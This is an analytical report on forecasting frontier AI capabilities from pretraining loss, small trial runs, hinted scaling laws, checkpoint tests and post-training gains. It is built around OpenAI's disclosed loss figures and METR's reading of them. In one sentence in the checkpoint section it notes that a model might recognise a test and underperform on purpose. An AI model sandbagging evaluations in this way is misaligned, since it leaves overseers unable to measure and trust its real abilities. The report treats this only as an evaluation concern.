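Public clues had suggested that OpenAI's pretraining stalled and then recovered. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong commentator gw (2026) considers it common knowledge that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outsiders who followed these remarks had the right general idea but could not tell how long the stall had lasted or how large the recovery was.

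On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gave the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that was held back from training. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, lists some approximate values. The right-hand column converts each loss into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token.

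| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent model that Pachocki did not name | 0.76 | 47% |

Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two joined lines to the data, leaving out a model that OpenAI had not released. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

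Even the slow early decline came mostly from the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, when the loss fell by about 0.08. A decline of 0.022 a year would add up to about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026.

Raschka saw the figures as the first information from a closed company to support the view that pretraining had not reached a plateau. But outsiders still could not see how much compute each model had used, and Raschka wanted the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. The missing compute figures matter because outsiders can't reliably infer compute from loss. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much effective compute if the exponent for the whole loss is 0.05, the usual figure, and about 1,000 times as much if it is 0.026, the lower value from Magic's largest runs. At 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, these increases correspond to 14 and 27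 points. OpenAI's staff don't face this twofold range because they can measure the exponent for their own recipe and test data.

OpenAI also gave results for only one kind of text, and outsiders could not tell what had caused the change in February 2026.

### The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's base models hardly improved for almost three years by this measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little. The larger GPT-4.5 did better, about as well as the much later GPT-5.5, but steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3.

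Capabilities rose greatly over the same period. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but a capability score of 149, up from GPT-4o's 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Techkoll quotes Kaplan's finding that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly increased capabilities, on the ECI and other measures, while hardly changing the loss.

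If OpenAI had disclosed its losses as it went along, an outsider who forecast o3 from its loss alone would have expected another GPT-4o and been 22 points too low. Extending the old trend of 8.3 points a year over the 11 months between the two releases would have predicted a gain of about 7.6 points, which was still about 14 points too low. The accurate loss figure would have made the forecast worse because the outsider, unlike OpenAI's staff, would have known the loss but not what OpenAI planned to do after pretraining.

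### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

The simplest explanation is that progress in pretraining really has accelerated. Mowshowitz thinks the figures should make people more confident that AI capabilities are accelerating and will probably continue to. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, possibly as early as 2027, and expects AI to contribute to them.

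gw argues that a backlog of delayed research explains most of the jump. OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary research to a new model, and then scaled it up using compute that it had not been able to use well before. The dates allow for this. Spud came out at about the time of the break, five or six months before the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra by gw's estimate, and outside estimates put the length of a very large run at three or four months. That leaves room for a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

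Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, includes unreleased models and partly supports each side. According to Techkoll, METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. A backlog at OpenAI may therefore not be enough to explain the speedup. But METR also noted that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, so some of OpenAI's sudden improvement looks like catching up.

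Capability scores give another reason to be careful about breaks in one company's trend. A second LessWrong commentator, nostalgebraist, separated the ECI trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-off boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, but that Anthropic got it later. With pretraining, OpenAI may have been the later one, neglecting it while reasoning models brought faster gains and then catching up.

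The two explanations imply very different forecasts. If OpenAI's loss continues to fall by 0.156 a year from 0.76, it will reach 0.70 in April 2027 and 0.68 in late May. If the backlog is exhausted and the old pace of 0.022 a year returns, it will reach those levels between mid-2029 and mid-2030. The losses of OpenAI's next two or three base models should mostly settle which explanation is right, and OpenAI's staff will see them first.

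### Could the break be an artefact?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. OpenAI tested its models on code, and recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* investigated this with 19 open-weight reasoning models. It measured the losses of their base models on mixes of code, web text and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data, and found that the three losses correlated strongly.

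This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The correlations were weaker for some individual datasets than for the mixes, and OpenAI's test used only one company's code. A correlation across many models can't show whether one company changed its data in early 2026. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the test code, later models with similar training might predict it unusually well.

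OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, as Mowshowitz notes. The main risk of a small set is probably that it covers an unusual type of code, rather than random error. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the average over only 10,000 independent tokens would be 1.5 / √10,000, or 0.015, a tenth of the difference between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. Real tokens are not independent, which makes the error larger, but every model predicts the same text, so part of the error cancels in a comparison between two models.

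A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the comparison. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token contains more of the text and is harder to predict. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.91 / 0.95, or about 0.96. An uncorrected curve would hide some of the progress made after GPT-4, and the real break in 2026 would be smaller than it looks. The switch can't explain the fast decline in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

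### Why the capability indices did not break trend

If better prediction makes a model more capable, a sudden improvement in loss should also show up in capability scores. Techkoll reports that METR found no break at that time in either the ECI or its own index, the MCI. Claude Fable 5.2 was well above the ECI trend in November, but it is an Anthropic model, so its score provides little evidence about the effect of OpenAI's pretraining.

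On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation in a research note. They think models also differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens, such as by reasoning longer. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even if the base model's loss hardly changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they measure the two kinds of progress together. OpenAI's models could therefore have improved steadily overall, first mainly through better use of tokens and later mainly through better pretraining. METR describes such notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

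This can probably be only part of the answer. Assuming an exponent of 0.05 and 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, the fall in OpenAI's loss was worth about 2 points a year before February 2026 and about 15 points a year afterwards. If OpenAI's models gained 14 points a year throughout, everything other than pretraining must have contributed 12 points a year before the break and nothing after it. This is hard to believe, because OpenAI was still doing large reinforcement-learning runs. The conversion from loss to ECI points probably overstates the gain in ability for this test set, or OpenAI's post-training had not yet made full use of the better base models.

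Results from WeirdML fit METR's explanation. Epoch AI notes that this benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and scores on it did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived. Models had fewer ways to turn extra output into a higher score. Retesting OpenAI's models with a small, fixed allowance of output tokens would be a better check. If METR is right, the models' scores should then follow the loss more closely and show a clearer break in 2026.

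### Comparing two companies' losses

An analyst can't tell which of two companies has the better base model by comparing their published losses. OpenAI and Anthropic used different test data, and nobody outside OpenAI can test another model on OpenAI's private code.

Companies also use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a file of 4,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If the other's splits it into 1,250, the loss per token is 0.72, which makes the second model look much stronger.

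Dividing by the length of the text solves this problem:

loss per character = loss per token × number of tokens / number of characters

Both models then have a loss of 0.225 per character. OpenAI staff responded to this criticism by saying that such an adjustment would not be difficult. Ivanov made one to compare open-weight models.

Differences in training data are harder to correct for. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because a model can do well on that text simply by having trained on similar material. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data increased compute efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better models increased it 3.7-fold. If frontier companies also owe much of their progress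 to data, changes in loss on one kind of text could misstate how much a base model has improved overall.

Comparisons between successive models from the same company are safer, and Mowshowitz considers them the most important at first. A forecaster can use them if the company keeps the test set fixed and discloses any change of tokenizer.

### Loss as a limit

Pachocki published the figures as part of a proposal for developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. He accepted that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. The lowest loss that any model could reach on OpenAI's code is unknown. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has the full loss curve and expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about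 0.68 to 0.70 on this code, but he does not know what they will be. Publishing the curve therefore could not tell outsiders which dangerous abilities will come next.

Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures but raised three objections to using loss as a limit:

- It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning.
- It is easy to game.
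- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

Ivanov's study supports the first objection, since newer open-weight models score higher than older ones with the same loss. Ivanov also gives an extreme example of gaming, in which a model never produces the letter Z and so gives zero probability to any token that contains it. Because loss is the negative logarithm of probability, the model's loss on ordinary text would be infinite, however capable it was. A company could make subtler changes that raised the published loss but did little harm to the abilities it cared about.

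OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' losses when no limit was based on loss. If a binding limit were, a company near it would benefit from reporting a higher loss than it measured, and forecasters who believed the figure would underestimate its model. An outside evaluator could reduce this risk by measuring the loss directly on new text of its own choosing.

### The size of the error

The estimated errors from not knowing a model's compute, its architecture and algorithms, and its data are 3, 2 and 1.8 ECI points, which combine to about 4. A disclosed loss would remove most of this error, but the analyst would still have to convert the loss into an ability score. In Ivanov's analysis, the base model's loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in the 19 models' ECI scores. If those scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the unexplained part had a standard deviation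 of about 2.5. Some of that must come from differences in post-training, so 2 points is a reasonable estimate of the error from the conversion alone.

Knowing the loss would then remove 16 − 4 = 12 units of variance and reduce the standard deviation of a typical forecast from 6 points to 4.9. An analyst would gain about as much by learning both the exact compute and the full details of the architecture and algorithms.

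If the capability threshold is 4 points above the central estimate, an analyst who doesn't know the loss would put the chance of crossing it at 25%. Learning the loss would typically move the central estimate by 3.5 points, the square root of 12. A loss good enough to raise the estimate by that much would increase the chance to 46%, and one bad enough to lower it by that much would reduce the chance to 6%.

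This estimate assumes that the company has published losses for earlier models on the same text, and that the analyst gets the new figure before release. OpenAI's disclosure mostly fails the second condition, because nearly all its figures are for models that people can already test. Only the figure for the unreleased model helps to forecast something outsiders have not seen. A single loss from a company that had published no others would help forecasters very little.

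For a threshold in one dangerous field, the same reduction would lower the standard deviation from 8 points to 7.2 at best. The reduction would probably be smaller for biology, because loss on a company's code is a poor measure of how much virology the model has learned. Even for general ability, a standard deviation of 4.9 points equals about four months of progress at the recent pace. Much of that uncertainty comes from post-training, which raised OpenAI's scores by more than 20 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in the loss.

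## Small trial runs and checkpoint evaluations

Loss predicts any single skill poorly, so developers also forecast test scores directly. They extrapolate from small trial runs before a large run and test checkpoints during it. Outsiders can do neither for a closed model, because the company does not release its small trial models or unfinished checkpoints.

### From small models to a test score

A common method has two steps. The developer first uses the scaling law from its trial runs to predict the large model's loss. An S-shaped curve fitted to the same small models then converts that loss into a score on a particular test:

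score = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (loss − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, and a is the maximum gain over guessing. L₀ is the loss at which a model has made half of that gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose b is 25%, a is 70%, L₀ is 0.80 and k is 40. A model with a loss of 0.90 would score 26%, and one with a loss of 0.80 would score 60%. If the developer predicted a loss of 0.80 and it came out at 0.81, an error of about 1%, the score would be 53%, which is 7 percentage points lower than predicted.

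The best-known early example of such forecasts is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss on the company's own code. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how staff made a very close prediction shortly after the run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and no partial results from the run itself.

Staff also predicted part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. They worked with the logarithm of the pass rate, which followed a simple law:

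−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

C is the training compute, and α and k are constants fitted to the small models. If the left-hand side starts at 4 and halves with each tenfold increase in compute, the typical pass rate rises from 2% to 14%, then 37%, then 61%. The logarithm of the pass rate changes steadily enough to extrapolate, even though ability seems to appear suddenly on a chart of pass rates.

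OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. The published forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

Even OpenAI's staff could not have predicted GPT-4's performance on Hindsight Neglect by extrapolating from smaller models. In this task, a model must judge a bet by its odds and ignore how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

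Outsiders could not repeat any of these forecasts because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute. Its charts show the smaller models' compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

### Why loss is easier to predict than answers

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why multiple-choice scores are less predictable than loss. The researchers used open models from five families and 12 benchmarks, and traced the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score on each question.

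The loss on a multiple-choice question depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, out of all the text it could produce. The score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, because the tester compares only the listed options and marks the model correct if the right one has the highest probability.

Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if the three wrong options get 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 50% and the others get 5% each, even though its loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

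On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly the models' results on each question correlated with their training compute. When they used the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After rescaling, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Using a Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore the correlation because the score also depends on the wrong options.

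These shifts need not average out over a whole test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is almost as probable as the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of each question. This may not work, because models that gave the correct answer the same probability could differ by several orders of magnitude in the probability they gave the wrong options. A developer can at least try this, since it can record these probabilities for every trial model.

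### When small models score zero

A worse problem with tests of dangerous skills is that small models usually fail every task. A model that completes none of 40 hacking tasks might have a true success rate of 0.1%, but it might also have one of 7%, since it would then still fail all 40 about one time in 20. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, those two rates are 21 ECI points apart, or about a year and a half of progress. Many S-shaped curves would fit such results equally well but give very different forecasts for a large model.

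The developer could let the small model try each task many times. But at a success rate of one in 10,000, the model would need about 10,000 attempts per task to succeed once. Measuring the probability that the model gives to a known correct solution would take less compute, but the eventual score may not follow that probability closely.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, making the test easier until small models can score something. It tries three kinds of hint:

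- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution.
- Masking shows it the whole solution with some of the words hidden at random.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger "teacher" model help choose each token. The tester adds the teacher's raw scores for the possible next tokens, multiplied by the hint level, to the small model's own.

The researchers gave each model hints that revealed varying amounts of the solution. Scores rose smoothly as the hints revealed more, even for models that scored near zero unaided. Models in Delphi, an open series trained with one recipe, scored close to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, until training compute reached 10²² FLOP. But with half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%.

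A larger hint affected the score in much the same way as more compute, so one formula can cover both:

score = the larger of F and G + (A − G) / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

C is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute and H is the hint level. F is a minimum score, G and A are the bottom and top of the S-shaped curve, and the three β values set its position and steepness. Along the rising part of the curve, a hint at level H has the same effect on the score as multiplying the compute by 10^(β₂H/β₁).

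The developer fits this formula to the small models' scores at every hint level. To forecast the large model's unaided score, it sets H to zero and C to the planned compute. The hinted scores help determine where the curve rises, which unaided scores of zero cannot do.

Across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The tests were GSM8K, the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. In one case, a standard curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted a score of almost 100% for a larger one that scored 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

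In the most ambitious test, the researchers used Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP. That model scored 25.9%, and the hinted forecast was within 3 percentage points. A standard curve was 13 percentage points too low, and still 12 too low when fitted to models of up to 10²² FLOP. If GSM8K's slope lies between those of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, the hinted forecast's error is equivalent to at most 2 ECI points and the standard curve's to between 4 and 11. At 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, the largest of the small models was about 27 ECI points weaker than the 10²³ FLOP model.

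That result used logit mixing, with a Llama model as the teacher. The teacher had the full solution in its prompt and had to share a tokenizer with the Delphi models. At each smaller compute budget, the researchers also averaged the scores of three models trained from different random starts. With one model per budget, the average error over nine forecasts was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. A developer can easily do the extra runs, since three at 10²⁰ FLOP take 0.3% of the compute of one at 10²³.

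Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try hints on any safety tests, but they suggest that for tasks with many steps, a tester could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish it. In hacking, this might mean starting the model halfway through an attack. This requires an existing working attack, which is much easier to get for known software flaws than for the novel attacks in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

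Hints could also make it cheaper to compare recipes. On AIME, one attempt per problem with a hint ranked seven models with nearly equal scores about as well as five attempts without hints. If this also held for hacking tests, the saving would be large, because one attempt at a simulated network attack run by Britain's AI Security Institute costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model.

### Forecasting the rest of a run

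Once the large run has started, the developer can also use the run's own early results. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, built a small neural network that sees the first 20% of a training run and forecasts the model's scores over the remaining 80%. It works as follows:

1. The developer tests each checkpoint on a task and records the score and the compute used since the previous checkpoint.
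2. For the latest checkpoint, the developer also records the probability that the model gave to each of 256,000 tokens of held-out text.
3. The network compresses these probabilities into a short summary and combines it with the history of scores.
4. For any later point in the run, it gives a median forecast and a range.

The probabilities of individual tokens contain information that the average loss leaves out. A model that gives two correct tokens a probability of 30% each has an average loss of 1.20. A model that gives them 90% and 10% has the same average loss, but the two models may be good at different things.

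Hu and colleagues trained the network on 144 runs from DataDecide, the collection of small open models used earlier to compare datasets. They tested it on other runs, including models of up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different architecture. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve that predicts score from loss. The curve had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers gave it the true later losses, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

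About 90% of the improvement came from using a neural network with the earlier checkpoint scores, and only 10% came from the token probabilities. Adding the average loss to the earlier scores gave no benefit. An outsider who could ask a developer for only one thing might therefore learn more from past checkpoint scores on the same test than from the loss.

The network's ranges were also about the right width, since 77.6% of results fell inside the range meant to contain 80%. In 77% of comparisons between two runs, it correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score, compared with 64% for the S-shaped curve.

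The errors look small partly because these scores do not vary much. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, guessing the average score from the training data gave an error of 3.9 points. The S-shaped curve reduced this only to 3.6, and the network to 2.0. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which scores were also hard to predict in DataDecide, the network's error was 5.3 points.

Hu and colleagues used only classification tasks, on which a model can score well above zero by guessing. If every checkpoint so far had failed every hacking task, the network would have no rising scores to extrapolate from.

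### Open and closed models

Academic researchers developed both methods without access to any company's private files. They could do this because open projects publish models trained with the same recipe at several sizes, along with the compute used and often checkpoints from the middle of training. Anyone with enough hardware can run these models on hinted questions and read the probability of every token.

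An outsider studying a closed model has only the few versions the company sells, which may have been trained with different recipes and whose training compute is usually secret. The outsider could still test the company's smaller released models with truncation and masking, which need only a prompt, but usually could not plot the results against training compute. Observational scaling laws can use public benchmark scores in place of compute, but an unreleased model has no public scores.

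A company can add hints to its own trial runs, but this helps it forecast a competitor's model only if the two training recipes are similar.

### What checkpoint tests add and miss

A developer with a checkpoint from late in pretraining has little left to extrapolate. The table shows the remaining gain, estimated at the earlier rate of 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute (range 6 to 11).

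| Share of pretraining compute used | Remaining gain in ECI points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 6.0 to 11.0 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 4.2 to 7.7 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.1 |

Halfway through a run, uncertainty about the exchange rate adds less than a point of error in either direction. The real gain could still differ from the estimate, because the model's size is fixed during a run and developers often change the training settings near the end. Checkpoints also reflect any faults in the actual run, which trial runs cannot reveal in advance.

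A pretrained checkpoint has learned only to continue text, so it may contain a lot of knowledge about software flaws and still be unable to use tools or carry out an attack over hundreds of steps. This limitation matters far more for reasoning models such as o3 than it did for GPT-4, which did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

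A developer can give a checkpoint a short round of post-training before testing it, much as Magic did with its small pretrained model. The score is better treated as a lower bound, because the finished model will get more training and probably better tools.

Companies also test models during and after post-training. Through these tests, Moonshot caught Kimi K3.1 Pro's rising hacking ability before release, and OpenAI learned in August that Astra might be Critical. A model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose, a possibility that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

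### Google DeepMind's internal index

Google DeepMind also tracks its progress on an internal capability index. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the index had risen at a steady rate, although Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and Google DeepMind concluded that AI had not significantly sped up its research as a whole.

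The public record was much patchier. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 on a separate public index on 30 September, two weeks before general release. That was 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 above the more than seven-month-old Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's last proprietary model outside its smaller Flash class. An outsider following only the larger models would have seen a single 23-point jump, and could not have told from that alone whether Google had improved steadily in private or made a sudden advance.

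Even the company's own data did not settle why its models were improving. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports an interview published on 29 November in which the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in their recent gains. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, because that report found that AI was automating some parts of research, and because Google had released three more Gemini 4 models since Argon. But a forecaster who attributed Argon's score to extra compute would expect the old trend to continue unless compute kept growing faster, while one who credited AI's help might expect the trend to steepen.

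### Insider and outsider errors compared

The table compares these results with those of the best public method in Pimpale and colleagues' tests. The last column uses the slopes of ARC-AGI and WeirdML to convert each error into ECI points near the middle of a benchmark's curve.

| Information used | Typical error in percentage points | Error in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates and public scores | 8.2 | 1.6 to 4.1 |
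| Trial runs, standard curve | 21 | 4 to 11 |
| Trial runs with hints | 4.3 | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| True later losses, S-shaped curve | 3.6 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| First 20% of the run, neural network | 2.0 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

The studies used different models and tests and averaged their errors in different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the standard curve's error was more than twice the public method's. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose tests on which some of the models scored near zero, as small models usually do on dangerous tasks. A developer with trial runs but no good way to extrapolate from them may therefore forecast a threshold no better than an outsider.

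Checkpoint scores improve forecasts of general ability only a little if the analyst already knows the loss. With the loss alone, the forecast has a standard deviation of about 4.9 ECI points, or a variance of 24. About 4 of that 24 comes from uncertainty in converting the loss into ability, and most of the rest comes from post-training. If tests of the final pretrained checkpoint reduced the 4 to 1, the standard deviation would fall to 4.6.

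The gain is larger for a single dangerous field, because a checkpoint's score on a biology or hacking test also reflects how much relevant material the model has learned. The earlier estimates for one field were errors of 3 points from compute, 2 from architecture and algorithms, and 4 from data, which make up 29 of the 64 units of variance. If field-specific checkpoint scores replaced these three errors with one of 2 points, the variance would fall to 39 and the standard deviation from 8 points to 6.2. Learning the loss would reduce the standard deviation only to 7.2 at best. But if the checkpoint fails every task even with hints, its scores will add little to what the loss already shows.

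## Planned post-training and testing conditions

Two companies could turn identical pretrained models into very different ones, because after pretraining a developer still chooses how much reinforcement learning to do, which tasks the model will practise, which tools it will have, and how much computing it can use for each answer. Even release announcements give little detail about these choices. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "years of research and big bets" in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, a description with no quantity that a forecaster could use.

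### How much post-training can add

Developers do reinforcement learning in rounds. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 512 problems per round and 16 attempts at each, so even a short run of 200 rounds took about 1.6 million attempts. The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning varies widely between models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1.

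Three Chinese companies have each released a model both with and without training for extended reasoning. The table gives Epoch AI's September 2026 scores for each pair.

| Without extended reasoning | ECI | With extended reasoning | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 5.5 |

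The gains are so similar that measurement error could explain the differences. An outsider who knew only that a company was about to add reasoning to an existing model could have forecast the result quite well.

It is harder to forecast how far a company will go after that first step. On the same scores, GPT-4o was at 129.1 in August 2024, o1-preview at 135.8 in September, o1 at 142.7 in December and o3 at 147.1 in April 2025. The gain over GPT-4o ranged from 7 to 18 points, depending on how far OpenAI took its reinforcement learning. Forecasters could not have predicted this gain from the pretraining loss, which hardly changed.

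### Progress at a fixed pretraining loss

Ivanov's regression on 19 open-weight reasoning models gives an average for this kind of progress. It fits a straight-line formula to models released between January 2025 and July 2026:

ECI = a + b × pretraining loss + c × release date

The formula fits the scores closely (R² = 0.90). The value of c is 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), so a model released a year after another with the same loss should score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% of that rate (interval 35% to 75%).

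If a company's next open model has the same loss as its last one, released nine months earlier, a forecaster should still raise the predicted score by about 5 points. Not all of that increase comes from post-training. The company may also have changed its pretraining data in ways that improve test scores without lowering the loss on Ivanov's texts, as happened with the small models trained on educational web pages.

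Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. It may not, because developers of open models can train on the outputs of stronger closed ones, so part of the 6.9 points may be easy catching up that a leading company can't do. The balance can also differ greatly between companies and periods. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so almost all its progress in those years came from sources other than lower pretraining loss. Variants of the analysis, such as one limited to a single developer's models, could change the estimate more, although the error bars of every variant still included 52%. If governments capped pretraining loss, companies would also put more effort into post-training, so the past rate would be a poor guide to future progress.

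All 19 models in the study are reasoning models, so the data contain no change as large as the introduction of reasoning, which further limits the study's use for forecasting.

### Gains expressed as extra training compute

Researchers were trying to measure post-training gains before reasoning models appeared. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more training compute a model would have needed to get the same gain as each improvement gave. If an improved model does as well as an unimproved one trained with five times the compute, the *compute-equivalent gain* is 5. They calculated these gains from other researchers' published results, so many of the figures are only lower bounds.

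| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Teaching the model to use tools such as a calculator and search engine | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
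| Running the model as an agent (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
| Training the model to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20. At 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, gains of 5 and 20 would be worth about 6 and 12 points if they applied to every benchmark, but the last row shows that they don't. Davidson and colleagues also warn that extra pretraining improves a model much more broadly.

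The same method gives a broadly similar answer for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates a gain of about 10, or 9 ECI points, for early reasoning models on two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test. That is somewhat more than the 6 points in the three Chinese pairs, probably because long reasoning helps more with mathematics and science than with most other subjects.

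### How predictably reinforcement learning scales

If a developer could predict the result of reinforcement learning in advance, an outsider's error would come almost entirely from not having the developer's files. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test how far such predictions are possible. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of each run:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

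R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the score starts at 25%, the ceiling is 61%, M is 3,000 GPU-hours and B is 2. The score would be 43% after 3,000 GPU-hours, 54% after 6,000, 59% after 12,000 and 60% after 24,000.

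In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score at 100,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other. If the test's slope lies between those of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a 2-point difference corresponds to an error of at most about 1 ECI point.

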